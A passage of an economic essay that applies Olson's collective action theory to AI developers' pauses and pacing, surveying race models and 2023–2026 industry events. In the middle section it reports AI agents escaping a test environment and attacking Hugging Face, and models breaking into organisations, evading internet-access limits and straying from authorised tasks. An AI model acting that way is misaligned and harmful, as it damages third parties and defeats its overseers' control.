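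The last row of the table shows the more serious problem. The company with the triple stake loses by pausing if rivals take up more than a sixth of the work it gives up. If companies outside the group take up half of what all five give up, the five gain nothing even if they all pause. An outsider gains what the others give up, as with Olson's exclusive goods. Chamberlin and Hardin accepted his conclusion about such goods, so both views predict that restraint is easier among a few companies than among many and that it requires nearly all of them to take part.

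A binding rule changes this, because a company can then pause without worrying that the others won't. A law that made all five companies pause would be worth 10 to each, so any one would gain by paying for a lobbying campaign that cost 8 and was sure to succeed. The same is true of ten companies, since ten pauses worth 2 each also bring a benefit of 20. The companies would be like the workers who voted for the union shop. But the law would also have to cover the outsiders, some of whom may be in other countries.

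| Good | Olson's prediction | His critics' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Published safety research** | A few leaders supply some of it, and growth in their number reduces it | One provider may be enough, and growth does no harm or helps |
| **Rules for all developers** | The leaders can lobby unaided, but users and the public need selective incentives | The leaders can lobby, and a few people with large stakes may do it for the public |
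| **Restraint on pace** | Easier for a few, and nearly all must take part | The same |

### Whether another developer adds danger

Restraint is only partly an exclusive good, because a company that slows down also lowers the risk of a disaster for everyone. Economic models of AI development differ on how the number of developers affects that risk.

In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of ability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A number *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to another. At *e* = 1, it minds as much as it would a disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster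 is

1 − *μ*/(*en*)

or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. A team that cuts its safety a little raises its chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or nine. But its own carelessness matters only if it wins, which happens once in *n* races, so teams in a crowded race have less reason to be careful. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity reduces these figures to zero and 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge and to trust one another.

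They found one exception, when each team knows its own ability but not the others'. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. If ability counts for much more than cutting corners, extra teams make the race safer. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = ½, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026) also finds that more competitors make a race riskier. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they shift towards speed when the industry's resources are spread among more companies. Beyond a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose the winner gains 100 if AGI goes well, every company loses 100 if it ends in disaster, and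 the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Winning is then worth −20 on average. But a company that drops out while an equally careless rival carries on can expect −60, so it does better to stay in.

Giving each company more resources lowers the risk of disaster if there are fewer companies than this number, and raises it if there are more. The article from UChicago Harris therefore describes limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. It also suggests a cautious public project, which could encourage private companies to be more careful.

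A year earlier, one of the three reached the opposite result. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that a technology causes a catastrophe if any developer loosens its restrictions beyond some unknown point. Looser restrictions also make a developer stronger in the competition for a prize. This is Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, except that the weakest link gains an advantage. All developers end up equally reckless, because anyone more cautious than the rest can loosen its restrictions without adding to the danger. A single developer would have no competitive reason to take risks, so the worst case is two developers, and each additional one makes the outcome safer.

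The table compares the two models. For Polborn's, the prize is set at a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. If one of two rivals is 1 per cent stronger than the other, its odds of winning are about 3 per cent better than even under weak competition and about 35 per cent better under fierce competition.

| Developers | Chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues (*μ* = *e* = 1) | Polborn, weak competition | Polborn, fierce competition |
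|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 50% | 7% | 42% |
| **5** | 80% | 4% | 32% |
| **10** | 90% | 3% | 21% |

With two developers and fierce competition, both accept a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe, although neither would accept more than 9 per cent to be sure of winning.

Polborn's result follows from two assumptions. When there are many developers, a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. A catastrophe also harms each developer just as much however many there are, or as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". Olson's critics make the same point about some goods, which benefit each person just as much however large the group is.

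Polborn's result is less comforting than it looks because it holds constant how much the most reckless developer wants the prize. That developer alone determines the danger, and a larger field is more likely to include a very reckless one. If ten developers include one that values the prize five times as highly as the others, the chance of catastrophe under weak competition is 11 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for two ordinary rivals. Oliver and Marwell's argument about rare generous members follows the same logic, except that here the rare member does harm. Polborn's figures describe the safest outcome that could last, but complete recklessness by everyone could last too.

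### Whether rivals can see each other stop

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information made the race in their model more dangerous. With two teams and *μ* and *e* both 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 67 per cent once the teams know their own abilities. But each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to the other. In newer models, companies watch their rivals and react, and more information mostly makes the race safer.

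In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why that is so hard to arrange. In its model, two firms each develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. Further development raises a firm's profits but risks ending both firms' profits forever. If another month's work would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent and carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 4 per cent, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too.

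If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes much past the point where both would do better to stop, because the first to stop knows that the other will then have no reason to continue. A footnote extends this argument to any number of firms, so having many firms need not by itself prevent restraint. But if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, and they certainly will if each also has too little trust that the other is rational.

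In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and there is a risk of disaster only while the leading firm is ahead of it. Firms race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, they may do either at disaster rates from 0.5 to 1. If it moves at 90 per cent of their top speed, that range is 0.1 to 0.2. At a disaster rate of 0.3, firms therefore race in the first case and hold back in the second. Published safety research, which one company might supply alone, could make it easier for all of them to hold back.

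Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm can keep a new system private for six months, and working safely would halve its research speed. By racing in secret, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. When the risk is in the middle range, firms may hold back only if rivals can react soon enough. Letting outside evaluators see systems before release would shorten the reaction time.

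Askell and colleagues describe the role of trust more simply. Suppose a company gains 10 if it and its rival both develop their systems carefully, loses 6 if only it is careful, gains 8 if it cheats while its rival is careful, and gets 0 if neither is careful. It should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 75 per cent likely to be careful. If inspections cut the gain from cheating from 8 to 4, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. But if cheating brings 12, the company does better by cheating even when it is certain its rival will be careful. Askell and colleagues left open how the number of developers affects cooperation.

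### The case against relying on a few leaders

Firms that can agree to slow down can probably also agree to raise prices, since both agreements depend on watching rivals and detecting cheating. Suppose five companies agree to skip a new product version. Each saves 30 in development costs and loses only 20 in sales, because customers have nowhere else to go. Each company is 10 better off even if the new version would have been safe, so their willingness to pause is weak evidence that a pause is needed.

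Askell and colleagues are aware of this danger. They point out that a price war is a collective action problem for companies but good for their customers, and that antitrust law exists to protect that kind of competition. They want companies to cooperate on safety while still competing in research. That distinction works for shared safety tests, but not for an agreement on pace, because such an agreement limits research.

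Rules can also shut out newcomers. A testing requirement that costs every developer the same amount is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue but may be unaffordable for a start-up. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, among them the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Investors in start-ups have an interest in making this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong. A rule that keeps rivals out gives its supporters an exclusive good as well as an inclusive one, and outsiders can't easily tell which one the supporters are lobbying for.

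Mergers have a similar weakness. They may end a race, but the merged company still weighs the risk of disaster only against its own profits. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm without a rival also keeps going until the extra profit no longer justifies the risk to itself. In the earlier example of three precautions, a merger of all five companies would lead to the second precaution but not the third.

Finally, a small circle of cooperating leaders cannot control someone outside it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a hypothetical founder who doesn't mind losing money, believes he has solved the problem of making powerful AI safe, and releases his system despite warnings from the few outsiders who know about it. The founder doesn't want a share of what the leaders gain by holding back, so they have little to offer him. Stopping him would take a law that binds people who never agreed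 to it. Olson thought large groups get most of their collective goods through this kind of compulsion.

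## 2023 to 2026: what the leading AI companies did

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies stopped, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Olson and his critics would both have expected the companies to continue, because a company that stopped had no assurance that its rivals would too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later gave another reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

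### Joint bodies and separate promises

Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but xAI did not. The Forum set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers, with money from the companies and several philanthropists, and it publishes reports on how to test for dangerous abilities. Anybody can use this work, and the sums are very small for these companies. Because a few leading companies and rich donors paid for it, the fund is consistent with both Olson's thesis and the critical-mass reply.

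In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses they find. They can withhold it from nonmembers, so it is closer to a selective incentive to join than to a collective good for the industry.

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a US government body test their models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the agreements as the first of their kind. Three months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, had made a broader promise to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Each company chose its own level, so joining committed it to little.

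Anthropic had made a more demanding promise on its own in 2023. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The condition makes sense because, as in the earlier pause example, pausing alone achieves little if rivals take up the work, and a company with a long lead has less reason to worry about that.

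### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests.

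Both companies then stopped some of their work. The first three rows of the table come from their own statements, and the last two from reports by the Associated Press, the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Training to prepare its newest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
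| **OpenAI** | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Until 28 August | The same |
| **Anthropic** | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training tasks | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | The three break-ins |
| **OpenAI** | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From late September, until it trusted its new safeguards | An agent got past limits on internet access, and others had probed US government websites |
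| **OpenAI** | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably keep to its authorized tasks in internal tests |

In every row, the company that paused had just had an accident or a bad test result. The pause made everyone else a little safer without their contributing, but the company also had private reasons to stop, much as Portugal had private reasons for its high defence spending in 1964. OpenAI might have paused even if it had cared nothing for the rest of the industry.

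Anthropic's handling of an earlier model, Mythos, is a better example of a company giving up an advantage through restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held the model back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei wrote this months later, and only Anthropic knows how large the lead was.

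### The employees' letter and the call to slow down

As the accidents came to light in July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI research.

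Signing the statement took almost no effort, so Olson could treat it as he treated voting, as an effort too small for people to weigh. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a better reason for signing when he wrote that the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Players in an assurance game lack that kind of knowledge.

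In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever others did, but wrote that the second needed the whole industry and, in part, the government's support.

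This division is what one would expect from a company in a race. Such a company gives up some secrecy and a little time by admitting evaluators, but it could lose the lead by slowing down alone.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

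Meta stayed out. According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. As with any exclusive good, a company behind the leaders has the most to gain if they slow down and it does not. Zuckerberg may also have believed that each company could judge its own models.

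Antitrust law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement on pace as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids. An exemption for joint research gives only partial protection. Critics have already called the informal agreement of 12 September a cartel, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Antitrust law reduces a small group's advantage in bargaining, so the lack of a joint pause may reflect legal risk as much as free riding.

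Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may have found a partial way round this collective action problem. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three were planning a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. A government agency supervises FINRA, as it does the nuclear industry's self-regulator, and brokers who deal with the public must join. A body with those powers would be more like a closed shop than a voluntary club.

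### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarizes the four commitments. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorized behaviour, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee these measures.

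The accord is voluntary, and none of its four commitments limits the pace of development. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the accord's 308 words contain no deadlines or penalties, and that every leading laboratory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. That may be why Meta, which had resisted the call to slow down, also signed.

Promises like these may be easier to enforce than they look. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that broke a public promise. That would slightly discourage companies from breaking the accord, though signing it would still be easy.

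### Which pledges the companies kept

Anthropic acted first on independent evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and model design.

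In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. The finding, which came out of the arrangement, was useful to outsiders and awkward for Anthropic, and it led to calls for new regulation.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part as six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see. Apollo has the right to explain those limits publicly, which makes it easier for outsiders to judge the pledge.

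In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, says only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

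Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord, a weaker commitment, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Anthropic did better, though perhaps not perfectly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that neither company gives evaluators all the access an employee has, because both have intellectual property to protect. The company bears the risk to its intellectual property, while everyone who wants to check on the company benefits from the access, so both theories would predict somewhat less access than is best for the public.

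On 30 November Amodei announced the biggest sacrifice so far. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. Amodei said no accident had prompted the delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan, he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

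Anthropic appears here as Olson's large member, or his critics' critical mass of one, bearing the burden of providing a good that its rivals also enjoy. But part of the benefit was private, because Anthropic wanted the time partly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. Those weights are the company's most valuable property.

Outsiders also can't check when Anthropic meant to start, as Tech Trenches complains. But it adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic's sales hardly paused, since it released two upgraded models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google must have planned these well before it could react to Anthropic's delay,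 so they don't show that it took up the work Anthropic gave up.

Anthropic's new rule on AI that helps build its successors requires a much shorter wait than the company wants for the whole industry. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it to make future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and supposes that dangerous abilities might be six generations of models away. Over six generations, the waits would total 12 weeks under Anthropic's rule and 12 to 18 months under Amodei's proposed law. Olson's thesis and the critical-mass reply both predict a shortfall of this kind, and both allow a company to campaign for a rule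 that it would not follow alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says his company's voluntary steps are meant to show that it believes in the principles it wants in law. Among the promises described so far, fewer companies made the more demanding ones.

| Promise or action | Companies |
|---|---|
| **Set one's own limits on risk and respect them (2024)** | 16 |
| **Internal controls, an auditor and board oversight (September 2026)** | 6 |
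| **Evaluators with access like an employee's (September 2026)** | 2 |
| **Delay the next model's training without an accident (November 2026)** | 1 |

The comparison is rough, because governments chose whom to invite to the summit in Seoul and to the White House.

Most of the accord's commitments are not yet due. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. These dates fill one of the gaps that critics found in September, and the government secured them by calling the companies back to a meeting.

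### How few the leaders are

The size of the group depends on which companies are counted. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the frontier. Four companies endorsed a slower pace, and six signed the accord, although one of the six, Nvidia, mainly makes chips.

A joint limit on pace would also have to take account of followers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. Followers are also close behind on tests. In late September, Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, said that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44. All three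 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them trailed Astra by about 7 points, not much more than the 5 by which Astra trailed Claude. Index points don't translate directly into months or danger, but these scores show no obvious cutoff between leaders and followers.

No Chinese developer signed the accord. The signatories do include Meta, which released an open-weight model in August. But a company can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so even a perfect agreement among the six would leave existing open-weight models in use.

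Amodei hopes that slowing down could give companies an extra year or two to make AI safe, which is longer than the lead he claims American companies have over China. If they used all of that time and China did not slow down too, they would probably lose their lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to prevent this by restricting China's access to advanced chips, protecting models against theft, and stopping companies from training models on other companies' model output without permission. These measures might lengthen the lead. A follower that learns by copying may also slow down when the leader does, which would make the leakage smaller than in the pause example.

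After President Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology, with another exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. Amodei welcomed the channel. Olson would expect two governments to bargain more easily than dozens of companies, because the group is very small and each member can see a good deal of what the other does. But the channel requires almost nothing of either government and does not slow AI development in either country.

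Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to be the first to slow down. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's development. Both treated the lead in AI as an exclusive good.

### Other reasons to slow down

Legal pressure, as well as collective action, could explain what the companies did, particularly OpenAI. In November the state of California sued OpenAI over what the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The FTC had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies since September. A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to invite credible outsiders in, whatever it thinks of the industry's common interest.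 Altman made his original pledge two months before the California suit, so the suit can't explain it, but the Hugging Face attack was already public by then and could have led anyone to expect lawsuits.

The public is a latent group in Olson's sense, but an elected attorney general such as Bonta can act on its behalf. Like a political entrepreneur, an attorney general can take on the cost of a lawsuit in return for votes or reputation.

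Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft prospectus for a share sale when Amodei published his September essay, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. It listed on 19 November and announced the training delay 11 days later, and its shares rose by about 8 per cent early that day. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors did not think a six-week delay would hurt the company, but concedes that a stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy. A share offering can also discourage delays, because investors want growth. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

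Amodei offers his own commercial explanation, which he calls a race to the top. He says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In Olson's terms, talented recruits and customers are selective incentives. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters.

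The leading companies may benefit from the rules. According to AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors through compliance costs. If he is right, the companies are seeking an exclusive good. Government pressure also figures in OpenAI's explanation for its evaluators, which cited the accord it had signed at the White House.

A company could have several of these motives at once, and outsiders can't tell which one was decisive. OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents and came when lawsuits and regulation were likely. Anthropic's delay protected its property, pleased people who care about safety, and may have reduced its lead.

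What the companies did from 2023 to 2026 can't settle the argument between Olson and his critics. The same few companies appear in nearly every event, so the events are not independent, and most of them happened within six months. The number of leading companies also changed too little to compare a small group with a large one. The two sides disagree about published safety research, but few of the events concern it. Most concern restraint, on which they agree.
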